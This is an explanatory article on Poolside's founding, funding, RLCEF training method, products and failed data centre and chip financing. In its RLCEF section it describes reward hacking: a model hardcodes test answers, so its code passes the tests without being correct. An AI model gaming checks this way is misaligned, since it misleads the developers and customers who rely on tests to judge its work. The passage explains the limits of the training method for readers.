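# Jason Warner and Poolside: founding, funding, partnerships and strategy

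## How Warner and Kant founded Poolside, and who funded it to 2024

Poolside is an American artificial intelligence company that builds models for writing software. Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of GitHub, and the software entrepreneur Eiso Kant founded it in April 2023. They expected models that were good at code to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. By August 2026 Poolside had stopped building frontier models, the most capable of their time, after it failed to raise $2 billion for the chips it wanted. Nvidia, which designs those chips, agreed to pay $6 billion to license Poolside's model-building software and to offer jobs to 109 of its staff, according to TNW's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026). The founders stayed with what was left of the company.

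Poolside set out to build a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that a company can use as the basis for products such as a coding assistant. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until its output improves. Poolside kept the weights of its first models private. It later released some open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone can download and run them, under the name Laguna. Training runs on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. AI companies raise hundreds of millions of dollars before they have anything to sell in large part to pay for these chips.

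### Warner at GitHub, and the company he could not buy

Warner worked on tools for programmers before he moved into AI. He led engineering teams at Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of the Linux operating system, and then ran engineering at Heroku, a service for hosting web applications, from 2014 to 2017. In May 2017 he became chief technology officer of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, according to The Org's career profile *Jason Warner*.

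Warner did more at GitHub than his title suggested, running nearly everything except finance and sales. In 2024 he told Dare to Disrupt, a podcast about Penn State alumni, that the last founder still at GitHub had stopped coming to work and was looking for his own replacement as chief executive. GitHub was then little more than a place to store code, and Warner wanted it to cover all of software development, with AI throughout.

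GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, came out of that plan, and nearly every account of Poolside's founding mentions it. It is less clear how much of Copilot was Warner's own work. Poolside (2024), announcing its largest funding round, credited him with having incubated it. Warner told Dare to Disrupt that a very early version was in development before Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, but in the same conversation he placed Copilot among the products that followed the purchase. Both accounts describe him as an executive who sponsored the project, not as someone who trained a model himself. Of the two founders, only Kant had already run a company that trained models.

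In 2017 Warner tried to buy Kant's company and make it the AI inside GitHub. The purchase fell through, and the two men became friends. Warner did not name the company on the podcast, but the dates point to source{d}. Kant ran source{d} from 2016 to 2019, and its 40 people built early AI models of code and the infrastructure to train them, according to RAISE Summit's speaker profile *Eiso Kant*. Athenian, his analytics business for engineering teams, came afterwards, according to the World Economic Forum's *Eiso Kant*.

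Warner left GitHub in July 2021 to become a managing director at Redpoint Ventures, a venture capital firm. Bridgewater, the investment firm whose board he joined in 2024, dates his time at Redpoint to 2020–2022 in its biography, *Jason Warner*. Those dates appear to be wrong, because Newcomer (2023), in *Former GitHub CTO Jason Warner Raises $26 Million*, reported that he joined two years before May 2023 and only then gave up investing full-time. Warner still considered his work at GitHub unfinished. Microsoft owned the company and could decide its direction, and he thought the product had begun to stagnate again.

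Warner and Kant developed the plan for a new company while recording their podcast, *Developing Leadership*, Newcomer reported. They meant to call it Snowball, until trademark lawyers pointed out that a big cloud provider already had a product of that name. The name Poolside came from a meeting with one of the smaller cloud companies, before Warner and Kant had taken any investment. They discussed a deal in which the cloud company would pay for their computing in return for an ownership split of 49 to 51, modeled on OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft. The cloud company's executives did not want to talk in front of their own team, whose work the deal would have displaced, and suggested moving to the pool. No cloud company appears among the investors Poolside named in 2024, so the deal seems not to have gone ahead.

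### Who held which title

Warner was chief executive at first, and Kant was chief technology officer. *Investing in poolside* (Carbonara and O'Byrne) gave those titles in 2024, when Citi's investment arm, Citi Ventures, put money into the company. *Alien Intelligence* (Konrad, 2025) still called Kant chief technology officer on 19 June 2025. By 15 October, he and Warner were co-chief executives, the titles they used to announce a data centre project in Texas in a post that the American Public Power Association quoted.

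Later sources give Kant different titles. TNW called him simply the chief executive in August 2026, while Poolside's *Company Overview and Main Products*, an undated help page, still lists him as chief technology officer. The joint announcement is the better guide because both men signed it, and AI Engineer's *Poolside*, a 2026 company profile, matches it.

TNW also wrote that three founders were staying after the Nvidia deal, but did not name the third. This is very probably Margarida Garcia, who had worked at source{d} from its earliest days, then at a genomics company and a venture capital firm. MIT Technology Review's *Margarida Garcia*, a speaker biography from 2025, describes her as "a founding team member" and vice-president of operations. If she holds the title of co-founder, Poolside did not use it in its 2024 and 2025 announcements, which named only Warner and Kant as founders.

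### The first $126 million

Start-ups usually raise money in rounds, starting with a seed round and followed by a Series A, a Series B and so on, and founders and investors agree a new price for the company each time. Reports from the time show that Poolside received $26 million and then $100 million, though some accounts combine these into a single seed round of $126 million in 2023.

On 24 May 2023 Newcomer reported a seed round of $26 million, including $20 million from Redpoint, whose Erica Brescia joined the board. Warner was only then stepping back from his post at Redpoint, so most of Poolside's first money came from his own colleagues. They knew him well, which gives their investment some weight, but it is weak evidence of what outsiders thought of the plan. Warner told Newcomer that Poolside was aiming for a model with a trillion parameters and that the only competitor it thought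 about was OpenAI, though $26 million was not realistically enough to build such a model or compete with OpenAI.

On 24 August, Sifted's *US AI startup Poolside raises $126m seed round and relocates to France* (2023) reported a $100 million extension to the May round, led by the French billionaire Xavier Niel and the American venture firm Felicis. Other French investors included the business angel Rodolphe Saadé and the public investment bank Bpifrance. Poolside had fewer than ten employees at the time.

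Sifted added the two sums together, and on the same day so did Redpoint partners Brescia and Effron (2023) in *Former GitHub CTO Raises $126M to Build AGI for Software Creation*. The single figure of $126 million comes from these reports. Poolside's October 2024 announcement divided the money differently, into a $26 million seed round led by Redpoint and a $100 million Series A led by Felicis, which explains why the next round was a Series B.

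Poolside's valuation in 2023 is less certain. Dayan (2025), in *Poolside*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, puts it at $526 million. Dayan does not specify whether this is pre-money (the agreed worth of the company before the new investment) or post-money (the same figure with the investment added). It looks like a post-money figure, made up of $400 million and the $126 million that Poolside had raised. In 2024, when Poolside was seeking a valuation of about $2 billion, The Information reported that this would be roughly four times the previous one, which also fits the $526 million figure.

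Confusion about where Poolside was based also dates from the August round. Sifted's sources said the company had opened a subsidiary in Paris and decided to move its headquarters there. A year later Berthelot and Ghosh (2024), in *AI startup Poolside nears $3 billion valuation before ever releasing product*, still called it Paris-based. But in October 2024 Poolside itself said its headquarters were in the United States, and its help page specifies San Francisco.

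In an October 2024 interview with Sifted, *We have to build a very strong revenue engine*, Garcia said that about 80% of Poolside's 62 employees were in Europe and that the team met every month in Paris. She said Poolside had found that it could attract more senior engineers in Europe, but she expected the American share to grow as the company hired staff to work with customers.

### The $500 million Series B

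In June 2024 Poolside was seeking a much larger round of more than $400 million, with Bain Capital Ventures in talks to co-lead it, according to a TechCrunch story that SemiWiki reposted. The Information reported that the company hoped for a $2 billion valuation but had not yet released its coding assistant or earned revenue. By 12 September Poolside was in talks to raise nearly $500 million at a $3 billion valuation, Berthelot and Ghosh reported for Bloomberg. Investors had seen a demonstration of a product that generated code.

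On 2 October 2024, Poolside announced that it had closed a $500 million round led by Bain Capital Ventures. This brought the total raised since its founding to $626 million.

Most reports valued the company at $3 billion, but Dayan gives $2 billion. On the day of the announcement, Poolside declined to confirm the higher figure (Leprince-Ringuet, 2024, *AI startup Poolside raises $500m Series B*). A day later, in the Garcia interview, Sifted wrote that the company had confirmed a post-money valuation of $3 billion. At that valuation, the $500 million investment would buy about a sixth of the company, and the pre-money valuation would be $2.5 billion, which does not match Dayan's figure either. Dayan's figure is more likely the valuation Poolside had been seeking earlier in the year.

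This valuation was nearly six times the 2023 figure, though Poolside still had no product on general sale. It was also high for a coding start-up. By Dayan's figures, Cognition had raised $175 million at a $2 billion valuation that April, and Magic had raised $320 million at about $1.6 billion in August. The amount Poolside raised was less unusual among companies that trained general-purpose models. Mistral, in Paris, had recently raised €600 million.

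Bain partner Enrique Salem explained the firm's investment by pointing to Poolside's training method, reinforcement learning from code execution feedback (RLCEF), which rewards a model when the code it writes works. He said nobody else had proved such an approach at scale. Salem had an interest in saying so, and few people outside Poolside and its pilot customers could check the claim because the models were still in private trials.

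The other financial investors included DST Global, StepStone Group, Schroders Capital and Premji Invest, and both Felicis and Redpoint put in more money. Several of the corporate investors had a business reason to invest. Citi Ventures, Capital One Ventures and HSBC Ventures all belong to banks. Kant said that week that Poolside was testing its assistant inside organisations with 5,000 or more developers, including some of the world's largest banks, so the three were backing a product meant for companies like their parents. Poolside did not say whether any of them was a customer. eBay Ventures and LG Technology Ventures also took part, as did Nvidia, which made the chips that Poolside needed the money for.

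Poolside first spent the round's money on those chips. It said the capital had allowed it to bring 10,000 Nvidia GPUs online, and called this one of the largest training clusters in the world. Warner said on Dare to Disrupt that fewer than 15 companies in the world had clusters of more than 10,000 H100 or H200 chips, Nvidia models of the time, and that only four or five of those were start-ups. He gave no source for the count.

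Poolside relied on other companies for computing power. In 2023 it worked with Scaleway, a cloud provider in Paris, and by September 2024 it had signed several deals with Iris Energy, an Australian data centre company that also served Bitcoin miners. Warner did not expect this to be enough for long, and thought Poolside would eventually have to build its own data centres. He said OpenAI had proved that scale matters and that every company trying to build frontier models was now on the same "treadmill" of ever larger clusters.

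The rest of the money was for research staff and sales. Paul St. John, who had run global sales at GitHub, had already joined as chief revenue officer in April 2024. Garcia said the company was in a hurry to make sales because she did not think investors would keep spending at this rate for much longer, and Poolside would need strong revenue of its own to keep competing.

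## The founders' case: models trained for code and run inside the customer's systems

Poolside's plan for earning that revenue rested on Warner and Kant's expectation that software would be the first broad field in which AI overtakes people. A computer can check code by running it, so a company can generate its own training data instead of waiting for people to write more. They also thought that anyone who wants AGI must own the models, because the important abilities arise in training. In the meantime, they expected large organisations to pay for models that ran on machines those organisations controlled, which would fund the work towards AGI.

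### From code to AGI

In *Poolside's journey to AGI*, Warner and Kant called software development the fastest route to AGI. They meant long projects with many steps. Building a large system requires understanding the part of the world it serves, planning the work and weighing alternatives, and they thought those abilities made up much of human intelligence. Poolside would first help developers, then let anyone build software by directing an AI, and finally extend the same abilities to every other field.

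Warner expected AI that mastered software to spread into general use. He told Dare to Disrupt that most people expected the reverse, that general-purpose AI, the kind OpenAI and Anthropic make, would take over software. He thought drug discovery and self-driving cars mattered too, but he had no special insight into drugs and no passion for cars.

Warner's bar for AGI was an AI that can do the equivalent of a person's information work. At a Fortune conference in May 2025, he said it could arrive within three years (Pringle, 2025, *Every young worker can have an ‘infinitely patient, senior’ leader*). Kant similarly predicted, in an article by Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), that the gap between human and machine abilities would close dramatically in the next 18 to 36 months.

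The last step in the argument, from software to everything else, is doubtful. A program either compiles or it doesn't, but no comparable test exists for a legal brief or a hiring decision. Warner and Kant described their technical assumptions as strong beliefs "weakly held", to be settled by results. They later wrote a second essay with the same title, *poolside's journey to AGI*, with two of Poolside's founding engineers. In it, Wang, Zinov and colleagues proposed that a model could also learn from ordinary text by trying different trains of thought that might explain it. They told readers who wanted to know more to apply for a job, and gave no results for the proposal.

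By late 2025 the founders no longer presented their models as specialists. In *AGI*, a conference talk, Warner and Kant (2025) offered Poolside's next model to companies such as Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and Kant added that the current model wrote good bedtime stories. The third step of the plan may have come early, but it is at least as likely that a good coding model has to be a good general model, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic had always approached the problem.

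### How RLCEF works

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Wang and colleagues saw two problems with relying on this method. The supply of difficult, high-quality text is finite, and most of it shows only a finished product, such as a program, without the reasoning and failed attempts behind it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when they work, produces new data during training.

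It needs a dependable way of scoring each attempt, which is easier to find for code. Warner described software as almost fully deterministic because code must follow the rules of its language and run, and it usually produces an error when it fails. He allowed that some of software is a matter of taste.

Poolside's form of reinforcement learning, RLCEF, starts with a real open-source project. Poolside packages the project with everything needed to build and test it, in a sealed environment where mistakes do no harm. The model receives a task, such as fixing a bug, and writes several solutions. Poolside's system runs each one and turns the results from the compiler and the project's tests into a reward. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the model more likely to write the kind of code that scored well.

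Suppose a calendar program mishandles 29 February, the project has ten tests, and the model makes four attempts at a fix. The reward for each attempt is the share of tests it passes.

| Attempt | Result | Reward | Difference from the average of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does not compile | 0 | −0.6 |
| B | Passes 6 tests | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | Passes 8 tests | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| D | Passes all 10 | 1.0 | +0.4 |

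The update makes code like D's more likely, code like C's slightly more likely and code like A's less likely, while B has no effect. Nobody had to write a correct answer. Comparing each attempt with the group's average is a common method of reinforcement learning, though Poolside's formula may differ.

The method's main limit is that code can pass the tests without being correct. In the same example, suppose the tests cover only 2020 and 2024, and attempt D simply contains the right answers for those two years. It earns the full reward even though it would fail in 2028. Researchers call this reward hacking. Attempt C might be a sound general fix with a small formatting error, yet it earns less. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that developers of frontier models have begun to encounter reward hacking in training on coding tasks. Poolside describes on its website some of the reward hacks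 it has found and the remedies it is exploring. Better tests help, but a test suite rarely covers everything a customer cares about, such as whether the next programmer will be able to read the code.

According to Amazon's *poolside and AWS announce strategic agreement to enable secure customized generative AI* (2024), Poolside's RLCEF used about a million container images (the packaged environments) and ran 10,000 code executions a minute. That is 14.4 million executions a day, or 3.6 million tasks if each took four attempts, as in the example. Dayan reported that the code came from more than 500,000 open-source repositories.

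There is independent evidence that this general approach works. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to improve their code based on the results of running it, and reported gains on programming-contest problems. This supports the founders' technical judgement but weakens their commercial claim, since other researchers could evidently develop a similar method. Kant more or less conceded this in the 2025 talk. He said that combining reinforcement learning with language models had felt like one of the most contrarian opinions in the world for Poolside's first 18 months, but was no longer contrarian.

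### Malibu and Point

Poolside's first two models were Malibu and Point. Point completed code as a developer typed, so it had to be fast. Malibu, the larger model, answered questions in a chat window and handled longer tasks such as writing tests and documentation or reorganising old code. Developers used both through Poolside's assistant, which ran inside ordinary code editors.

Sources disagree on how much code Malibu could take in at once. This limit, the context window, is counted in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Dayan gave more than 1 million tokens for Malibu and 100,000 for Point. Poolside's own figures for Malibu are far lower. The release notes *Malibu 2.1* give 32,000 tokens, and Poolside gives 128,000 for the later Malibu 2.2. The company's documentation is the better guide to what customers could use. At roughly ten tokens per line of code, a ratio Dayan used for another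 company's model, Malibu 2.1 could read about 3,200 lines at a time and Malibu 2.2 about 12,800. A bank's systems can run to millions of lines, so the assistant would have had to pick out the relevant parts.

Poolside also offered to fine-tune the models, meaning to train them further, on each customer's code and documents, giving the customer a private model adapted to its internal libraries and habits. Warner argued in Amazon's announcement that most developers work in large organisations, which need this kind of tailoring. The idea is reasonable because public models have not been trained on a bank's private code. But a general-purpose model can also be given the relevant files along with a question, so the value of fine-tuning depends on how much better it works than this. Sacra's analysis of the business, *Poolside custom deployed models*, listed proving that advantage as one of the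 conditions for winning customers.

Malibu 2.2 could work as an agent, using tools over many steps. In the late 2025 talk, Kant had it convert a small database program from Ada, an old language still used in defence systems, into Rust, a modern one. It wrote 1,152 lines, and the result ran with a few compiler warnings. He then asked for a way to scroll back through earlier commands, and the agent added it. The founders had picked the task for this live demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how the model performed on other tasks. In notes from January 2026, Poolside listed trouble following instructions as a known issue in Malibu 2.2.

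### Owning the model, and the example of Cursor

Warner and Kant chose to train their own model rather than build their assistant on another company's. They believed that major abilities emerge during base model training, and that fine-tuning only makes those abilities accurate and useful. If so, a company that starts from someone else's model can't go far beyond it.

EMEA Tribune's *Poolside CEO says most companies shouldn’t build foundation models* reported that in March 2025 Warner advised most companies that wanted to build foundation models to make applications instead. According to Dayan, he made an exception for companies committed to advancing intelligence as a core ability, which is how he saw Poolside. The advice is consistent with Poolside's strategy, but it also implies that building models is a poor business for companies without that commitment. Bain Capital Ventures' *poolside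 is Scaling a World-Class Research Team to Help Billions Code* quotes Kant as saying that a company without sufficient computing power is "just not in the race".

Cursor, a code editor made by the start-up Anysphere, was the strongest counterexample to the founders' case. By Dayan's figures, its annual recurring revenue grew from $4 million in April 2024 to $300 million by May 2025, when Poolside's product was still not open to the public. Cursor ran on a mix of general-purpose and specialised models. GitHub Copilot, which Warner had once overseen, let its users choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anysphere and GitHub did not have to train a frontier model before releasing their products, and they could adopt better models as they appeared.

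Kant expected the way people use coding tools to keep changing, as it already had from completion to chat to agents, so a popular editor might not stay popular. Poolside would therefore concentrate on the underlying models. Warner named four rivals, Cursor, Windsurf, Cognition and Replit, as possible customers for the next model, which was due in early 2026 and which he said would match the four leading models. Selling to them would mean competing directly with OpenAI and Anthropic on quality and price, which Poolside had chosen to specialise partly to avoid.

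Poolside also faced competition from free models. Kant observed that most companies doing their own reinforcement learning and fine-tuning started from open-weight models such as Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. A company that wanted a private coding model could therefore download one and adapt it without Poolside. But all three are Chinese, which probably made them hard to accept for the defence customers Poolside sought.

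### Inside the customer's security boundary

Most coding assistants send a company's code to the AI provider's servers. Poolside instead let customers run its models on their own machines (on-premises deployment) or in a private section of a cloud service, and in both cases neither code nor data went back to Poolside. Carahsoft, a company that sells software to US agencies, also offers Poolside's models for systems with no outside connection (air-gapped systems) on its page *Accelerate Government Innovation with Secure, AI-Enabled Models for Software Development*. Compressed versions could run on workstations in the field.

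Carahsoft also advertises that Poolside left copyleft code out of its training data. Copyleft licences let anyone use a program, but usually require people who distribute software built from it to release their own code on the same terms. Corporate lawyers worry that an assistant will reproduce such code without anyone noticing.

RLCEF suited this way of selling because Poolside drew its training tasks from open-source projects and could improve its main models without seeing what customers did with them. But this left Poolside with less usage data. Sacra noted that Cursor and Windsurf controlled both the editor and the stream of usage passing through it, which shows what developers accept and what they delete. In *First Code, Then AGI*, a May 2025 episode of the Chain of Thought podcast, Warner and Kant discussed the "devil's trade" of data privacy and their focus on "high-consequence systems",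 where faulty code can do serious damage.

Those systems belonged mostly to defence, government and finance. Warner said in late 2025 that Poolside had spent the past year working in government and defence, and that nobody in his audience would have used the product unless they worked for an intelligence agency or a defence contractor. Such customers won't give an agent unrestricted access to their data. Warner said he could not enter half of their buildings and that an agent needed similarly strict permissions.

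Windsurf also offered the privacy of an installation that customers could host themselves, but Poolside did more work for each customer. Its engineers joined the customer's teams to connect the models to code repositories, testing environments and audit systems. In Sacra's view, this slowed sales but led to larger contracts that customers were less likely to cancel. A customer told Dayan that prices varied with usage, the type of GPU and the support required.

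It also required staff Poolside did not have. Customers told Dayan that the small team and after-sales support were a major drawback as of December 2024, and Dayan concluded that Poolside could not adequately support large organisations with complex software. Dayan does not name the customers, and there may have been only a few. But their complaint is easy to believe, because a company of about 60 people, most of them not in sales or support, would struggle to install and maintain private systems at several banks at once.

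In 2025 Poolside bought Fern Labs, a start-up whose three early members had all worked at Palantir, a data company known for placing its engineers with customers. According to AI Engineer's company profile, the purchase gave Poolside more engineers who work this way and Bridge, a system for coordinating several agents. Air Street Press' *Investing in Fern Labs to unlock multi-agent systems* describes agents that worked for up to ten hours on a single piece of software, such as a copy of the messaging service Slack. Air Street had invested in both companies and introduced Kant to Fern's founder, so its account is not independent.

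It also compared those ten hours with a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the best models could reliably handle only tasks of under an hour. The comparison is misleading because METR measures how long a task would take a skilled person, whereas Fern's ten hours were running time, which can be long even for an easy task if the agent is slow.

### What AWS promised, and what arrived

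A large cloud company could reach far more customers than Poolside's own sales staff. On 4 December 2024, AWS and Poolside announced a multi-year agreement at AWS's conference in Las Vegas. Customers could already run Poolside on EC2, which rents out computers by the hour. They would "soon" be able to use it through Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs models from several companies so that customers don't have to install them. Poolside would also use Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, to run Malibu and Point more cheaply. By the following April it planned to train models on the newer Trainium2 as well, and expected to save 40%.

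Bedrock mattered most for the support problem, but accounts of when Poolside's models became available there conflict. In its April 2025 article, AWS reported that Malibu and Point had recently become available on Bedrock, and quoted Warner as saying that customers could use Poolside like any other AWS service. Yet in his talk late that year, Warner said that access through Bedrock would come later, with the next model. AWS's product page, *poolside in Amazon Bedrock*, was still labelled "coming soon" in June 2026. Some customers may have had early access, or AWS may have written its article expecting a launch. Either way, the Bedrock service was almost certainly not generally available 18 months after the announcement.

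That left Poolside dependent on direct sales, which outsiders had no way to judge. When Konrad interviewed the founders in June 2025, they would say only that they worked with the public sector and with companies in defence, financial services, industrial manufacturing and software. They named no customers and gave no revenue figure. Defence customers often insist on secrecy, which explains the missing names, but Poolside could have disclosed its total revenue without identifying anyone. A start-up with sales anywhere near Cursor's would have had every reason to publish them, especially if it needed to raise more money.

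Kant answered the doubt without citing sales figures. He and Warner said they had the world's largest environment for executing code, and Kant argued that "it only takes one breakthrough to turn the tables on everyone". Such a breakthrough could have come from Poolside's research or equally from any competitor's, and the larger competitors could afford more attempts.

### Warner on risk and jobs

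Warner expected AI to equal people at information work within a few years, but in 2024 he told Dare to Disrupt that the "Terminator scenario," in which AI turns on people, was not real. He was more concerned about AI-driven bots, which he blamed for much of the abuse on Twitter, and about jobs that would change dramatically. He thought talk of extinction and mass unemployment was crowding out problems that already existed. The bots were certainly real, but he gave no reason for ruling out the larger danger. Many researchers who take that danger seriously worry that a system will pursue what its training rewarded instead of what its makers wanted, and reward hacking is a small instance of this.

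His later remarks were mostly about work. At the Fortune conference in May 2025 he said AGI did not have to mean replacing people. Companies could use it to cut staff or to get more from the staff they had, and he preferred the second because it offered more growth. A new programmer would have something like an endlessly patient senior colleague to explain old code. In a more sweeping essay, he and Kant looked forward to machines that could do most economically valuable work and leave people free to choose how to spend their time. Kant was more cautious when he spoke to the World Economic Forum, warning that such fast change would have "negative externalities" as well as benefits.

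## The doubt about money and computing power: the failed round and the Texas data centre

Poolside needed more chips to make more attempts at a breakthrough, and the main doubt about the company was that it could never pay for enough of them, however good its training method was. By October 2025 it had done its research on about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Kant valued that much computing at $150 million to $200 million a year, according to TBPN Digest's *Poolside's Eiso Kant on securing 40,000 GB300s from CoreWeave* (2025), a summary of an interview with him. He and Warner wanted at least four times as many chips, of a newer and faster kind.

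They also wanted to stop depending on other companies' data centres. Kant said that a company at the frontier had to own everything "from dirt to intelligence". Poolside wrote, "If you don't control your infrastructure, you don't control your destiny," in a post quoted in Data Center Frontier's *How CoreWeave and Poolside Are Teaming Up in West Texas* (2025). On 15 October 2025 they announced Project Horizon, a 2-gigawatt campus in West Texas that Poolside would develop, and a partnership with CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips.

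### The plan for Horizon

Poolside and CoreWeave made two arrangements, and each company was the other's customer.

| | Chip cluster | Horizon lease |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | CoreWeave | Poolside |
| Customer | Poolside | CoreWeave |
| Size | More than 40,000 GB300 GPUs | 250 megawatts, with 500 more reserved |
| Start | December 2025 | End of 2026 |

The cluster was for training Poolside's next models. The lease was to run for 15 years and would make CoreWeave the first tenant at Horizon. In the post that the American Public Power Association quoted, Warner and Kant wrote that the agreement "secures both our immediate and long-term compute needs". CoreWeave (2025) was more careful in its own announcement, saying that it would provide the cluster but only that it "plans to" become the tenant.

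Some accounts confuse the two arrangements. TBPN Digest reports that the 250 megawatts would arrive in December 2025, but nobody could have built that much at Horizon in two months. A cryptocurrency site's version of a Wall Street Journal story, *Poolside, backed by Nvidia, to build $16 billion gas-powered AI data campus*, gives the end of 2026, which is far more plausible.

The site covers 568 acres, according to Warner and Kant's post. It is part of the Mitchell family's Longfellow Ranch, according to The Real Deal's *Nvidia-backed firms plan massive West Texas AI data center* (2025). The ranch lies in the Permian Basin, one of the richest oil and gas regions in the world. Horizon would burn local gas in turbines derived from aircraft engines and use the electricity on site, with batteries and a grid connection as back-up. It would therefore not have to wait for a utility to supply 2 gigawatts,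 roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

Poolside planned to build the campus in eight phases of 250 megawatts. Factories would build the electrical equipment, cooling systems and computing halls, and trucks would deliver them to the ranch. Each hall would draw 2 megawatts, hold about 1,000 GPUs and start running as soon as it was connected, while construction continued around it. At that density, the first phase would have room for about 125,000 GPUs and the whole campus for a million. The cluster of 40,000 GPUs needed only about 80 megawatts.

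### Why Poolside wanted to be CoreWeave's landlord

It seems odd for a company to rent a site to the firm that rents it chips. Kant's explanation was that buildings with a power supply had become scarcer than chips or energy. A year earlier, he said, a company could get 50 megawatts within six to nine months. Now anyone who wanted 250 megawatts had to sign a 15-year lease worth billions of dollars and wait 18 to 24 months, which only the largest cloud companies could afford. Poolside could not sign such a lease itself, but with its own land and gas it could offer one to another company.

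CoreWeave would get room for its chips, and Poolside would get a tenant with a long commitment. That commitment probably mattered as much as the rent, because lenders are more willing to finance a data centre when somebody has already promised to pay for 15 years. Poolside would also decide how much of the computing power to keep for its own models and how much to release to the market. Air Street Press' *Compute, power, intelligence*, published by an investment firm that owned part of Poolside, added that ownership would protect Poolside's customers from swings in cloud prices.

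Kant was probably right about the shortage. But Horizon could not supply the computing for Poolside's next model, because the first phase was a year away. Horizon also needed a great deal of money. The cryptocurrency site gives $16 billion as the cost of the campus. TBPN Digest's *Poolside AI is raising $2B at a $14B valuation* (2025) instead describes $16 billion as the usual price of a campus this size, which Poolside hoped to beat with factory-built parts and cheap gas. As a rough guide, that figure implies about $2 billion for each of the eight phases.

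### The $2 billion round

Poolside needed another $2 billion for the cluster. On 30 October 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia to invest up to $1 billion in AI startup Poolside* cited a Bloomberg report that the company was in talks to raise that amount at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, four times its value a year earlier. Investors had committed more than $1 billion, including about $700 million from existing shareholders. Nvidia would invest $500 million at first, and up to $1 billion in total if Poolside met its fundraising targets. The hedge fund Magnetar was also in talks to join, according to Chang's *Nvidia reportedly considers up to US$1 billion investment in AI startup Poolside*.

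Some accounts give Poolside's valuation as $14 billion instead. That is the post-money figure for the same round, and Poolside would have reached it only if the round had closed.

The commitments were only promises, and at least one was conditional. TNW later wrote that Nvidia had "committed up to $1bn" in October, which makes the money sound firmer than it was. There is no sign that Poolside received any of the $2 billion. On the reported figures, with more than $1 billion promised and Nvidia able to add another $500 million, Poolside needed less than $500 million from anyone else. Either it could not raise that amount, or some of the promises fell through.

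Nvidia's interest is also weaker evidence that Poolside's models are good than it looks. Chang reported that part of the new money would pay for Nvidia's GB300 chips, so some of Nvidia's investment would have come back to it as sales. The $700 million from existing shareholders is harder to interpret, because they knew the company better than outsiders did but also had earlier investments to protect.

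### How Poolside lost the cluster

In an August 2026 letter to investors, Warner and Kant wrote that at the end of 2025 they had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 GB300 chips, due to come online in January. "We didn't close it in time, and we lost the cluster," they wrote, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. The $2 billion was more than three times the $626 million Poolside had raised in all its earlier rounds.

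The Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through* had covered the story four months earlier, in April 2026, with more about CoreWeave and the investors. Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the partnership had begun to falter late in 2025. They said Poolside could not bring the first cluster online by CoreWeave's deadline, and the two companies ended their contract. CoreWeave said that each company had chosen a different path for "strategic and timing reasons" and that it remained open to working with Poolside.

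Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the funding talks had stalled as well. They said Poolside had struggled to convince potential investors that it could train models as sophisticated as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The newspaper did not name the four or specify whether any of them was an investor, so this is a second-hand report of investors' reasons. The reported doubt was about what Poolside could build, and only indirectly about whether it could pay. The two were hard to separate, because investors wanted evidence of a frontier model before they paid for the chips that Poolside wanted to use to build one.

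In both accounts, Poolside missed a deadline and lost its computing power around the turn of the year. In the letter, the deadline was for raising money, while the Financial Times' sources described a deadline for getting chips running. These could easily be the same event, since CoreWeave was supplying the chips and had little reason to switch them on for a customer that couldn't pay. Poolside could also have missed a separate date for work at Horizon, but the first phase there was not due for another year, so the first explanation is more likely.

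The founders blame bad timing more than the record supports. TBPN Digest was already describing the $2 billion round on 15 October, the day the founders announced the cluster, so they had about 11 weeks before the end of the year, even if the final deadline gave them only six. They also called their computing needs secure before they had the money to pay for them. If six weeks had been too short, willing investors could have put their money into another cluster afterwards, but the talks were still stalled in April.

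At that point Warner and Kant hoped to revive them by releasing a model for outside developers by the end of the month. According to the Financial Times, they were betting that the AI market would be large enough for second-tier models to make money. They also saw an opportunity with the US government and defence contractors, after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its AI. This plan was reasonable for a smaller company, but far less ambitious than matching the four leading models with Poolside's next one.

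By August the founders had largely accepted the case against them. They still maintained in the letter that 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s would be enough for a model to rival the current frontier, which nobody can check because they never had the chips. But they thought the following year's models would need a cluster more than ten times larger. If that means more than 100,000 to 200,000 chips, then at $50,000 each the chips would cost at least $5 billion to $10 billion. They added that data centre space and computing contracts were scarce too. They had foreseen the need for space, since Horizon's first phase was meant to provide it on this scale, but they had not found a way to pay for it.

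### Horizon without CoreWeave

After CoreWeave left, Poolside held talks with Google and other cloud companies. It hoped for commitments that would support 400 megawatts of construction, according to the Financial Times' sources. One person familiar with Google's position said those talks were no longer active, but someone familiar with Poolside's strategy expected Google or a "stronger and better partner" to help buy the chips and finance the power. Poolside and Google declined to comment.

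The optimism had some basis. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were all competing for land and electricity. A site with its own gas could be valuable to any of them, whatever they thought of Poolside's models. In January 2026 Poolside had spun out its data centre business as Poolside Infrastructure Company (PIC), partly so that each business could attract its own kind of investor. It had also hired Phil Drury, a veteran Citigroup banker, to help raise money. The split suited the fundraising, but it undercut the original argument for Horizon, that one company should control everything from the power supply to the model.

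The only PIC financing on public record is a $63 million bridge credit facility to buy equipment for a data centre. The law firm Cahill (2026), which represented the lead arrangers, announced the facility in February. A bridge facility is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term finance. This one equals only about 0.4% of the $16 billion estimate for the full campus.

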